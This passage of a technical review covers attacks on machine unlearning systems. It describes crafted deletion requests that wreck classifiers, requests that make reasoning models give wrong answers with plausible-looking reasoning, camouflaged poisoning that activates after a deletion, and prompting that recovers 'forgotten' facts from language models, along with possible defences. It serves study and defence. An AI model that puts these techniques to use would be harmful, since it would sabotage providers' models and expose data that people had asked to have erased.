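# Security Threats and Attack Surfaces in Machine Unlearning Systems

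## How an unlearning system works and where it can be attacked

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of chosen training data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026), most of the early work was motivated by a legal problem. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data, and some demands arrive after a company has trained a model on that data. California and Canada have comparable laws.

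The reasons for removal have multiplied since then. *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) also lists copyright claims on training material and data that are outdated or were wrong from the start, a concern in fields such as healthcare and navigation. Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological or chemical weapons, and to repair models after someone has planted harmful examples in the training data.

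In each of these cases, a provider alters a working model, often in response to outside data and requests. Anyone who supplies training examples, requests deletions or queries the model before and after a change can gain some influence over the process or some information about it, and the provider can also cheat.

### Why deleting the stored record is not enough

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so as to reduce its error on the training examples. Erasing an example from the database afterwards leaves those numbers as they were. One measure of what stays behind is Feldman's memorization score, which Triantafillou and colleagues use to explain the problem:

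$$\operatorname{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the training data, and $x_i$ an example with the label $y_i$. The first term is the probability that a model trained with the example outputs $y_i$ for $x_i$, and the second is the same probability for a model trained without it. For example, if someone has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as a chair, a model trained on it may well output "chair" for that photograph, while a model trained without it would not. The score is therefore high, and deleting the file does not change it.

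The provider also cannot simply subtract the example's contribution. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, attribute this to how training works. Nobody has a practical way to measure how one example changed the parameters of a deep neural network. Training draws small batches in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Each update also builds on all the earlier ones, so an example seen early affects every later update.

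The target of unlearning is therefore defined by retraining rather than by subtraction. Let $D_f$ be the forget set, the examples covered by a deletion request, and let $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ be the retain set, the examples that stay. The ideal result is $A(D_r)$, the model produced by training on the retain set alone. Because training is random, $A(D_r)$ is a distribution over possible models, and unlearning succeeds when its output has the same distribution.

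This ideal model may still answer correctly about the deleted examples. If a forget set holds two pictures of circles and the retain set is full of other circles, a retrained model will still recognise the deleted ones. That is fine when the aim is to honour one person's erasure request, but it is a failure when the aim is to remove the concept "circle" or a model's knowledge of a weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for removing particular examples and "unlearning" for removing everything those examples represent. Concept removal should be judged against a model that never saw any example of the concept, but a developer often cannot list all the examples. Because most people still use "unlearning" for both aims, it covers both below, but much of the disagreement over whether a language model has "really" forgotten something comes from the difference between them.

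### Retraining, in whole or in part

Exact unlearning produces models with the same distribution as training without the forget set. Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ achieves this by construction, but it requires a full training run for every request or batch of requests.

Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation that retraining requires. The provider splits the data at random into $S$ shards and trains one model on each, without sharing information between them. Within each shard, the provider divides the data into $R$ slices and adds them to the training data one at a time, saving the model's parameters after training on each addition. At query time, all the shard models vote. When a deletion request arrives, the provider finds the shard and slice that hold the example, returns to the checkpoint saved just before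 that slice was added, and retrains only that shard's model from there without the example.

For one request the best-case speed-up over full retraining is $(R+1)S/2$. With the 20 shards and 50 slices that Bourtoule and colleagues used, that comes to a factor of 510. What they measured was far lower:

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 percentage points |
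| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 percentage points (top-5) |

Most of the gap arises because the factor of 510 assumes a single deleted example in the last slice of its shard. An example in an average position saves only about a third of its shard's retraining. Multiple requests also affect more shards. Eight requests placed at random affect between six and seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. The large accuracy loss on ImageNet occurs because each shard model is trained on too little data for a hard task. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points.

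*IDSISA* (2026) reduces scattering by grouping data by influence, so that deletion requests fall into fewer shards, and recovers accuracy by letting shard models learn from one another. But the original guarantee was easy to believe because the shards were separate. Once one shard model has learned from another, deleting data from the second shard also requires removing that data's influence from the first model. *IDSISA* needs a cascade of retraining, with a proof, to restore the guarantee over a sequence of deletions.

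SISA also has to be in place before training begins. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) judges sharding and checkpointing impractical for models already trained and deployed, and finds even partial retraining too expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

### Approximate updates

Approximate unlearning leaves the trained model in place and adjusts its parameters so that it resembles a retrained one. The most direct method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training moves the parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way on the forget set,

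$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The model gets steadily worse on the chosen examples. Nothing in the formula refers to the retrained model, however, so nothing tells the provider when to stop, and the damage easily spreads to data that should stay. Developers commonly add ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model steady. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the methods for language models, lists gradient ascent alongside negative preference optimization and representation misdirection. The last of these scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material.

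A more principled update estimates where retraining would have ended up. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, work this out for linear models such as logistic regression. Training has found the parameters $w^*$ at which the total gradient over all examples is zero. Remove one example and the balance breaks: the gradient over the remaining examples is now $-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the contribution of the removed one. A single Newton step uses the curvature of the remaining loss, the matrix $H$ of its second derivatives, to jump towards the new minimum:

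$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Statisticians call $H^{-1}\Delta$ the influence function of the example. For least-squares regression, the update produces exactly the retrained model. For logistic regression, it produces a model close to the retrained one, with a small residual gradient whose bound shrinks as the training set grows.

A model can still reveal a deleted point even when its parameters are close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training point affects only its own parameter, which is non-zero if the point is in the data and exactly zero otherwise. If an approximate deletion reduces that parameter from 1 to 0.001, the model is almost identical to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the parameter can tell that the point was there.

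### Certified removal

Certified removal is approximate unlearning with a proven bound on how far the result can be told apart from a retrained model. Write $U$ for the unlearning algorithm. It achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-certified removal if, for every dataset, every permitted forget set and every set $T$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in T] + \delta,$$

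and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In words: whatever test an observer applies to the model, the chance of any given result is nearly the same whether the provider deleted the data or never had them. The two chances differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.11, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is about 2.7. At $\varepsilon = \delta = 0$ the definition becomes exact unlearning.

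Guo and colleagues reach this bound by hiding the residual in noise. Before training, the provider draws a random vector $b$ and adds the term $b^\top w$ to the loss, which shifts the solution by an unpredictable amount. If the residual never exceeds a known size $\varepsilon'$, and the noise is Gaussian with scale $c\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$, then $\delta = 1.5\,e^{-c^2/2}$; for $c = 5$, $\delta$ is about six in a million. A stricter $\varepsilon$ needs more noise, which reduces accuracy. Residuals also add up over successive deletions, in the worst case in proportion to the number of deletions, so the provider must eventually retrain in full. An attacker can try to force that retraining sooner.

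The definition takes its form from differential privacy, which guarantees that outputs change little when one person's data enter or leave the training set. Providers usually obtain this guarantee by adding noise during training. Guo and colleagues point out that a differentially private model satisfies certified removal with no update, since it never depended much on any single example. Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept this as unlearning, because the example's influence is small but not zero, and forcing it to zero for every example would prevent the model from learning anything. They require the unlearned model to have the same distribution as one retrained without the example, while Guo and colleagues allow a bounded difference. A provider that advertises "deletion" should state which standard it means.

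The protection a certificate offers also depends on what the attacker can access. Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, argue that the standard definition guards against an implausibly strong attacker, who knows the entire retain set and can rerun the algorithm on it. Suppose a system trains on a small random sample of its data and discards the rest. When it receives a deletion request, it retrains on what is left of the sample. Neither the model nor the stored data now reveals anything about the deleted example, yet the procedure fails the standard test because a true retraining would have drawn a fresh sample. The definition is also too lenient in some respects. It covers the unlearned model but not other things the system stores, such as checkpoints. It also compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it does not protect against an attacker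 who kept the old model's answers.

Certificates are scarcest for the largest models. Lu and colleagues note the lack of efficient certified algorithms beyond convex losses, for which every local minimum is also a global one. Deep neural networks have non-convex losses. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, describes the accuracy and certifiability of most unlearning methods as poorly understood.

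### Who can attack, when, and with what access

Liu and colleagues classify attackers by role: data contributors supply training examples, requesters submit deletion requests, and model users send queries and read the answers. One person often holds several of these roles, since erasure laws let people request the deletion of their data from a model, and each additional role makes an attack easier. The provider trains the model, carries out deletions and runs the service, though separate companies may share these tasks. Liu and colleagues treat the provider as the party under attack, and Bourtoule and colleagues likewise assume it is honest, but a user who cannot inspect the model cannot rely on that assumption.

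An unlearning system has a training phase, an unlearning phase in which the provider acts on deletion requests, and a post-unlearning phase in which the changed model answers queries. The last two can overlap because a busy service handles queries and deletions at the same time, and a query that arrives before a pending deletion is carried out still reaches the old model.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters, algorithms and data, while a black-box attacker knows none of these and works from the model's answers. Grey-box access lies in between. Black-box attacks deserve the most attention from a provider because any customer can try them. They are also common. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists seven attacks that exploit the difference between the old model and the new one, and six of them can work without access to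 the parameters.

Most of the attacks build on a few older ideas. In a poisoning attack, the attacker places harmful examples in the training data, either to lower the model's overall accuracy or to cause a particular error, such as misidentifying one person. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in an image or a change too faint for a human to notice. Backdoors are hard to find because the model behaves normally on all other inputs.

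Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. It works because models tend to respond differently, often more confidently, to examples they were trained on. In a common version, the attacker uses their own data to train "shadow" models that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which examples the shadow models were trained on, they can train a classifier to recognise the signs of membership and then apply it to the target. A reconstruction attack goes further and recovers the content of the training examples.

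The table lists what a provider or user tends to assume at each point in the pipeline and the attack that breaks that assumption.

| Point in the pipeline | Assumption | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Data that look harmless now will stay harmless after deletions | Camouflage samples cancel the effect of poisoned ones until the attacker has them deleted |
| Receiving a deletion request | The submitted examples are the ones the model trained on | Altered examples make the update damage the model |
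| Running the update | Most deletions are cheap | Poisoned data use up the error budget and force full retraining |
| Releasing the new model | Observers see the new model alone | Comparison of old and new answers reveals or reconstructs the deleted data |
| Handling a series of requests | A deletion affects only the privacy of the person who asked | An attacker deletes his own data to learn about other people's |
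| Confirming the deletion | The provider did what it claims | The provider skips the deletion and passes the test anyway |
| Serving a language model | A model that no longer gives an answer no longer holds it | New prompts, or changes to the model's internal inputs, bring the answer back |
| Repairing a poisoned model | Removing the poisoned examples that the provider has found removes their effect | Part of the planted behaviour survives the repair |

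Defences lag behind attacks. Liu and colleagues' overview table covers twenty works on weaknesses in unlearning systems and lists no defence for seven of them.

### Checking the request and verifying the deletion

The request check is the provider's test of whether a deletion request is legitimate, which includes checking that the submitted examples are in the training set. The provider can compute a hash of each example, a short fingerprint that changes if the file is edited, and compare it with the hashes of the stored training data. This catches a requester who submits altered examples. It does not catch a requester who planted the examples during training, because they really are in the dataset. Rejecting such a request on other grounds may also conflict with the erasure laws that led to the system's creation.

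Unlearning verification is a user's or auditor's test of whether the provider carried out the deletion. A user might hide a backdoor in her data before handing them over, then try the trigger after the deletion. If the trigger still works, the data still influence the model. Alternatively, she can run membership inference on her own examples. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) treat verification as a separate step at the end of the pipeline and note that most studies stop before it. Liu and colleagues report that membership inference becomes less effective as evidence of deletion in larger models, which makes verification harder.

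### Unlearning in products

*SoK* describes a workflow for language models in which users who suspect that their data was used in training submit a request, the developer runs the unlearning, and an updated model is released. There is little public evidence that companies do this on live products. IBM's *Mengajar model bahasa besar untuk “melupakan” konten yang tidak diinginkan*, an undated article in Indonesian on teaching language models to forget unwanted content, says that IBM, Google and Microsoft are racing to get the technique ready for wide use, which suggests that it is not yet generally deployed. The article also mentions the lack of standard tools for evaluating the results.

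Press reports from 2026 point the same way. In May, the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) asked lawyers and policy experts what this would mean for AI models. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, said that models cannot currently forget specific data completely. He and others recommended safeguards on model outputs, such as filters, which hide personal information without removing it from the parameters. In the music business, companies reassure artists that they can remove a song from a model later. In *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026), Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy argues that this promise is close to fiction. Castle campaigns for artists and has a stake in the argument, but he is right that a contract keeping a song out of future training does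 not show that an existing model has unlearned it. A blunter remedy is to destroy the whole model, which the US Federal Trade Commission has required of some companies that built models on wrongly collected data.

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) adds a method of attack aimed at the labels of forgotten data. In November, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) presented a controlled study by Microsoft Research in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*. Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, while reworded questions and strategic prompts indicated that it had not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the researchers recovered the facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests. This maximum comes from an experiment, not from a break-in at a live service.

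None of these accounts describes an attack on a deployed unlearning service outside research. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because few providers document how they handle deletions in trained models, and a request that activates hidden poison would look to most of them like any other erasure request.

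## Crafted deletion requests that damage the model

Most unlearning algorithms take a trained model and a forget set and return a new model. Their designers assume that the forget set is part of the training data, but the algorithms don't check this. If a user asks to delete an image that the model never trained on, the algorithm still changes the model's parameters.

In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated a malicious user by making barely noticeable pixel changes to real training images and submitting the altered images for deletion. In the worst case, an image classifier's accuracy fell to 3.6%, compared with about 88% after an honest request.

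### How the attacker finds the images

Let $X$ be the pixels of the submitted images and $U(\theta, X)$ the model's parameters after the provider has unlearned those images. The attacker leaves the labels alone and looks for

$$\max_X \; L\big(U(\theta, X);\, D_r\big),$$

the forget set that makes the loss on the retain set as high as possible after the deletion. An ordinary adversarial example is an image altered so that the present model misreads it. Here the attacker alters images so that a future model will misread other people's.

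An attacker who has the parameters can search for $X$ efficiently because the unlearning step is itself a differentiable calculation. In the experiments, the provider ran gradient ascent for one pass over the forget set in batches of 128, so a request for 100 images or fewer led to a single update, $\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla_\theta L(\theta; X)$. By the chain rule, the effect of the pixels on the retain loss is

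$$\nabla_X L(\theta'; D_r) = \eta \,\big[\nabla_X \nabla_\theta L(\theta; X)\big]^{\top} \nabla_\theta L(\theta'; D_r).$$

The last factor is the direction in which changing the parameters would most hurt the model's performance on the retained data. The bracket describes how each pixel shifts the provider's upcoming update. Their product shows how to adjust each pixel to push the update in the harmful direction. Standard deep-learning software can compute this product without writing out the very large matrix in the bracket. The attacker changes the pixels slightly, simulates the deletion again, and repeats.

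Huang and colleagues also prove that such an attack exists in a simple linear model, where the reason is easier to see. Each of $n$ training examples $x_i$ has length close to 1 and a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. Training adds up the examples, $h = \sum_i y_i x_i$, and unlearning subtracts the terms that belong to the forget set. This is exact unlearning when the request is honest. If an attacker shifts each of $m$ submitted examples by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction $y_i h$, every subtraction also removes a small piece of $h$. Since $h$ has length about $\sqrt{n}$, the model reverses its answers on all the retained data once $m\varepsilon$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 training examples and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a little over 200 altered examples would be enough.

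The theorem covers only linear models with far more dimensions than examples, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that it explains their neural-network results. They suspect that in neural networks, small pixel changes cause much larger changes in the gradient. The linear case does show that a more accurate unlearning algorithm would not by itself solve the problem, because the attack works there even though the algorithm handles genuine requests perfectly.

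Without the parameters, the attacker cannot compute the gradient and has to estimate it. In the black-box version, the attacker draws a random pattern of noise $\Delta$, adds it to the images in one trial and subtracts it in another, and compares the retain loss after each trial deletion:

$$\nabla_X g \approx \frac{g(X + \Delta) - g(X - \Delta)}{2}\,\Delta, \qquad g(X) = L\big(U(\theta, X); D_r\big).$$

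If adding the noise did more damage than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images in the direction of the noise. The attacker can follow several candidate patterns at once and keep the most harmful one.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, and a ResNeXt-50 classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet. The provider used either plain gradient ascent or one of two variants designed to protect the retain set. One variant adds ordinary training on retained data, and the other penalises differences between the new and old models' outputs on those data. Requests covered 10, 20, 50 or 100 images, with five randomly chosen starting sets for each size.

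The table gives the average loss of test accuracy, in percentage points, under plain gradient ascent compared with an honest request of the same size.

| Images in the request | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | ImageNet, white-box | ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 62.4 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 69.3 | 53.8 |
| 50 | 80.8 | 14.2 | 86.2 | 50.4 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 10.1 | 88.3 | 23.7 |

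The white-box attack reduced test accuracy to as low as 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so the CIFAR-10 model was systematically wrong. The protective variants of gradient ascent made little difference. With both of them, the attack still reduced accuracy on retained data by up to about 90 points or more. Huang and colleagues could also target a single CIFAR-10 class while keeping the accuracy loss on the other classes below 10 points.

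For the black-box attack, the abstract reports final accuracies of 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure conflicts with the detailed results, where the largest loss of test accuracy is 38 points, which would take the model from about 87% to just under 50%. The ImageNet figure is consistent with the detailed results, but those results vary widely. With 50 images, the average loss was 50 points with a standard deviation of 45, so some starting sets destroyed most of the model's accuracy and others had very little effect. Black-box attacks also tended to weaken as the deletion requests got larger, probably because random noise is less effective for finding damaging changes when there are more pixels to adjust.

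All these figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. For each forget set, Huang and colleagues tried a range of attack settings and kept the most harmful result, and they ran unlearning on each altered forget set separately. A provider that pools many users' requests into one update might dilute the altered images, but the experiments do not test this.

### Deletions that remove more than they should

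A milder attack requires much less access. In *A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered a cloud company that runs a model for its developer. The company has test data but not the training data, perhaps because privacy rules prevent it from holding it, so users must send in the data they want the model to forget.

Hu and colleagues use the term over-unlearning for a deletion that lowers a model's accuracy more than deleting the unaltered data would. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs 90% of the time, and deleting some dog pictures would reduce this to 88%. If a user instead submits altered versions of those pictures and accuracy drops to 80%, the service has over-unlearned.

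Their simplest method blends a picture from one class with one from another, so that the model loses part of both. It barely works. When the user submitted 400 CIFAR-10 aeroplanes mixed half-and-half with cats, accuracy on cats was 1.4 points lower than after an honest deletion request. With 2,000 pictures, the difference was 8.1 points. The method had no effect on two harder datasets.

The stronger method moves each picture towards the model's decision boundary, where a slight edit would change the model's answer. The user estimates which direction to move the picture by querying the live model with slightly different versions of it and comparing the class probabilities. One version of the attack stops just before the boundary and the other just past it. Hu and colleagues argue that pictures near the boundary are more informative to the model, so unlearning them shifts the boundary further.

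On CIFAR-10, the model recognised 87.8% of aeroplanes before any deletion. An honest request to forget 400 aeroplane pictures reduced this to 81.7%, and a malicious request using altered pictures reduced it to about 29.5%. With 2,000 pictures, accuracy on aeroplanes was about 71% after the honest request and about 2% after the malicious one. The user could also influence which mistakes the model made. Of the 878 test aeroplanes the model originally recognised, it labelled 378 as cats after the user pushed 2,000 pictures towards the cat region, compared with five after an honest deletion of the same size.

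Overall accuracy fell much less, to 73.5% in the 400-picture case, compared with 79.3% after an honest request. The method was also weaker on a ResNet, where the extra loss was between 1 and 2.5 points. The main obstacle for a real attacker is the amount of data required. The 400 pictures made up a tenth of the training images in their class and the 2,000 made up half, far more than one person would usually contribute to a large dataset.

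### Wrong answers with plausible reasoning

Large reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. People often read those steps to judge whether to trust the answer, so a wrong answer does more harm when the reasoning supports it. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed deletion requests to make a model give wrong answers with reasoning that supports them.

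The attacker first writes a wrong answer to each target question, with reasoning that leads to it. The attacker then looks for training records whose removal would shift the parameters to make this output more likely. Long reasoning spreads the signal over hundreds of words, so Chen and colleagues give extra weight to a few influential words. To make a model misjudge a negative film review, for example, they favour words such as "excellent". In one successful case, the model called a negative text positive and cited the word "superior" as evidence.

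The attacker either requests the deletion of carefully chosen but unaltered training records or adds a string of 20 tokens (word fragments) to each record in the request. The altered records worked better because the attacker had more freedom to adjust them. When the request covered 5% of the training data, these records succeeded about three times as often as randomly altered ones. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave a wrong answer with reasoning that another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated as coherent.

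This evidence is early. The tests used only 20 target examples, so each one accounts for five percentage points of the success rate, and the main task was classifying short texts as positive or negative. Mathematics or medical advice could be harder or easier to corrupt. The attack is still worrying for a provider because it need not reduce average performance much. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues damaged a model's reasoning on the targeted examples without making its final answers worse.

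Deletion requests can also target a model's confidence. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes requests that leave the predicted labels unchanged but distort the model's confidence in them. This would matter in systems that send low-confidence answers to a human for review.

### How much the attacker has to know

The most destructive results come from an attacker who has the model's parameters, which is realistic if the developer has published them, but not for most commercial services. The black-box attack of Huang and colleagues does not need the parameters, but at every step the attacker has to learn the model's loss on the retain set after a trial deletion. A search of 1,000 steps requires at least 2,000 trial deletions on CIFAR-10, and about 10,000 at the ImageNet setting for which Huang and colleagues report running times. No provider is likely to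 carry out and reverse thousands of deletions for one user.

A more practical attacker would first develop the requests on their own model. Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, found images that damaged it, and submitted them as deletion requests to a ResNet-18 that someone else had trained. With ten images, the second model lost an average of 48 points of accuracy on the retained data, but with 100 images it lost less than four. An attacker with ten images and modest computing power is therefore a serious threat in this setting, although the two models shared an architecture and a dataset, both of which an outsider would have to guess.

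Knowing the provider's exact algorithm matters less. Images designed for one of the three gradient-ascent methods lowered the model's accuracy by more than 91 points under either of the other two. This shows only that the attack transfers between closely related methods, and Huang and colleagues leave other kinds of unlearning to future work.

The attacker does not need any training data either. Starting from random pixels, the black-box attack caused a loss of up to 67 points with ten images, more than when it started from real training images. But the most basic request check would reject random noise. The black-box attack on reasoning models has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues used records from a Twitter dataset to attack a model trained on film reviews, and a provider with a list of its training data could reject them because they were never in it. Chen and colleagues report high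 transfer between models, at 0.85 and 0.94 for two pairs, but these numbers are relative to the best result in the comparison and are not success rates.

Unaltered records would pass such a check, but the attacker must be entitled to delete them. Chen and colleagues select the most useful 1% to 5% of the whole training set. A real attacker would have to own those records, or have supplied enough data under different names to have a good selection. None of the three papers tests the combined limits of having few examples, no access to the model's parameters, no trial deletions and a request check to pass. Most providers would face an attacker with all of these limits, and the damage that attacker could do remains unknown.

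### Checking the submitted data

Huang and colleagues tested six ways for a provider to compare a submitted image with its records. To represent honest users, they re-saved training images as JPEGs at various quality levels, which changes the pixels slightly. A useful check has to accept these copies and reject the attacker's images.

Four of the checks use image hashes. Unlike exact hashes, these are designed to stay similar when two pictures look alike:

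- Average hashing shrinks the picture and records which areas are brighter than the mean.
- Difference hashing records whether each area is brighter than its neighbour.
- Perceptual hashing keeps the broad patterns of light and dark and discards fine detail.
- Wavelet hashing does much the same with a different mathematical transform.

All four have the same weakness. They ignore small changes so that honest copies can pass, and the attacker's alterations are small changes.

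The fifth check, LPIPS, compares the internal features that a neural network extracts from the submitted and stored images. It was very good at catching attacks when the alterations had no size limit, but it became the weakest of the six checks once the attacker limited their size. The sixth check measures the pixel-by-pixel distance between the two images, which requires the provider to keep the originals. It also failed, because the attacker had kept this distance small.

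Huang and colleagues scored each check by the probability that it would rate an altered image as more suspicious than an honest copy, with 0.5 being chance. Most checks scored above 0.7 against careless attacks. When the attacker limited the alterations, they often scored well below 0.5, because the attacker's images were closer to the originals than the honest JPEGs were. No threshold can solve this, since any that accepts the honest copies would also accept the attacker's images. Limiting the alterations made the attack only slightly less effective.

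Exact hash matching would reject every altered image in these experiments. This check is technically feasible. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a server that stores hashes of its training records and commits to them cryptographically, so that users can later check a deletion.

Exact matching would also reject many honest requests. Hu and colleagues point out that converting a picture from PNG to JPEG, or an error in transmission, would change its hash, and that a provider could be fined for refusing a valid request. The problem is worse for data collected from the web. A photographer may hold the original file while the provider trained on a thumbnail from somebody's blog, and the person in the photograph may have no file at all. Exact matching works best when people upload their data directly to the service and can later select the stored record from their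 account. If a separate company runs the model, a list of hashes would also create a privacy risk, because that company could use it to test whether a given person's picture was in the training data.

Hu and colleagues consider membership inference, which tests whether a model was trained on a given example, too computationally demanding and inaccurate for checking submitted examples, especially with models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data. A slightly altered copy of a training image might well pass the test anyway. They also doubt that general anomaly detection would work, because the provider has few examples of normal user submissions.

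Retrieval is probably the best of these options. The provider uses the submitted image only to search its records, then unlearns the stored original. A JPEG copy from an honest user still matches the right picture, and an attacker's altered pixels never reach the update. Huang and colleagues propose this defense but note that an attacker can still choose which images to submit. Among 3,000 random selections of ten real CIFAR-10 images, the worst gave an error rate of 30.9% on the retained data after gradient ascent, compared with 3.8% for a normal selection. An attacker would have to own such a combination and know it was harmful, so this is a much smaller risk. Retrieval does not protect against harmful data that the attacker planted before training, and it requires the provider to keep all the training data, which conflicts with the purpose of deletion.

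### Checking the updated model

A provider can also test the updated model before releasing it. A small test set will reveal an 80-point drop in accuracy within minutes, and the provider can return to the old model. The most destructive attacks in *Unlearn and Burn* are therefore less dangerous to a provider that tests each update. Subtler attacks are harder to detect. A test of overall accuracy could miss much of the damage to the aeroplane class in Hu and colleagues' attack, though a test of each class would find it. Even a test of each class would probably miss damage limited to 20 chosen questions or a change in the model's confidence.

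Restoring the old model also undoes the deletion. If the request mixes genuine personal data with altered copies, the provider still has a duty to remove the genuine data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) observes that even perfect unlearning can change a model in ways its owner does not want, and proposes a method to correct such changes afterward, whether or not anyone intended them.

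Testing one request at a time may also miss gradual damage. *FIT to Forget* (2026) considers an attacker who sends a language model's provider a rapid stream of deletion requests. Repeated updates can make the model lose abilities far beyond the requested data, which amounts to a denial-of-service attack. It would help to limit how often a user can trigger an update and to compare each new model with the original as well as the previous one.

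Honest deletion requests can also damage a model. *Confess What You Know* (2026) finds that forget sets for language models often do not match what the model has memorised, and that this mismatch can degrade the model.

### Submitting a name instead of data

Language model providers could stop accepting forget sets from users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, propose that the user supply only a name, with a short description if the name is ambiguous. They argue that forget sets are difficult to audit and can contain other people's data or a hidden backdoor. Uploading a forget set also exposes the information the user wants to remove.

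The MAGE system builds the forget set from the model's own output. It queries the model about the named person ten times and keeps the people, places and works that recur, on the assumption that repeated answers reflect stable memories. It then prompts the model for how each of these relates to the person and builds a network of associations. It uses this network to generate the forget set, which consists of questions whose answer is the person's name. It also generates questions about related people, which the provider can use to protect neighbouring knowledge.

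The user never handles the training examples for the update, so they cannot alter pixels or tokens. The forget set also reflects what the model recalls, which should reduce the mismatch that honest users can cause. When Li and colleagues varied the proportion of factually correct statements in the forget set from 0% to 100%, the result changed only marginally.

The deletion is not very precise. In tests on Llama-2-7b-chat, averaged over eight public figures, the strongest setting reduced the model's score on questions about the target from 0.68 to 0.33. Its score on related people and facts also dropped, from 0.69 to 0.40, and its score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 0.41 to 0.17. A comparison method that built its forget set from Wikipedia did similar damage, so the problem is not unique to the name-based approach. A malicious user could harm this model with a plain request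 to forget somebody famous, without any clever optimisation.

This makes it essential to know who is asking. Submitting a forget set is at least some evidence that the requester has the data, whereas anyone can type the name of a politician, a business rival or a critic. Li and colleagues recognise that providers must verify authorisation, but they do not test any way of doing so. An identity check would stop most impostors, but it would not settle whether a public figure may erase well-documented facts about their own conduct, or which of several people with the same name the model should forget.

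## Poisoned data that becomes active after a deletion

An exact hash match rejects deletion requests for altered images because the provider never trained on them. An attacker can avoid this by planting data before training begins. When the attacker later asks the provider to delete some of that data, every record in the request matches one in the training set.

Di, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Poison*, used this approach to create an error that appears only after a deletion. The attacker contributes two sets of images to the training data. The poison samples train the model to misread one particular picture, and the camouflage samples cancel that effect. The model behaves normally until the provider deletes the camouflage samples, after which it misreads the picture.

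Suppose a social media platform uses a classifier to sort images into "safe" and "unsafe", and an attacker wants a compromising picture of a politician to pass as safe just before an election. With ordinary poisoning, the error would be present as soon as the platform deployed the model, and somebody might find it before the election. Camouflage lets the attacker choose when the error appears by timing the deletion request.

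### How the camouflage cancels the poison

The provider trains on

$$D = D_{\text{clean}} + D_{\text{poison}} + D_{\text{camouflage}}.$$

The attacker then requests the deletion of the camouflage, which leaves

$$D - D_{\text{camouflage}} = D_{\text{clean}} + D_{\text{poison}}.$$

Di and colleagues describe a simple case in which the cancellation is perfect. There are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and the loss on an example is $-y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output. For every poisoned example $(x, y)$, the attacker adds a copy with the opposite label, $(x, -y)$. Together the two contribute

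$$-y f(x) + y f(x) = 0$$

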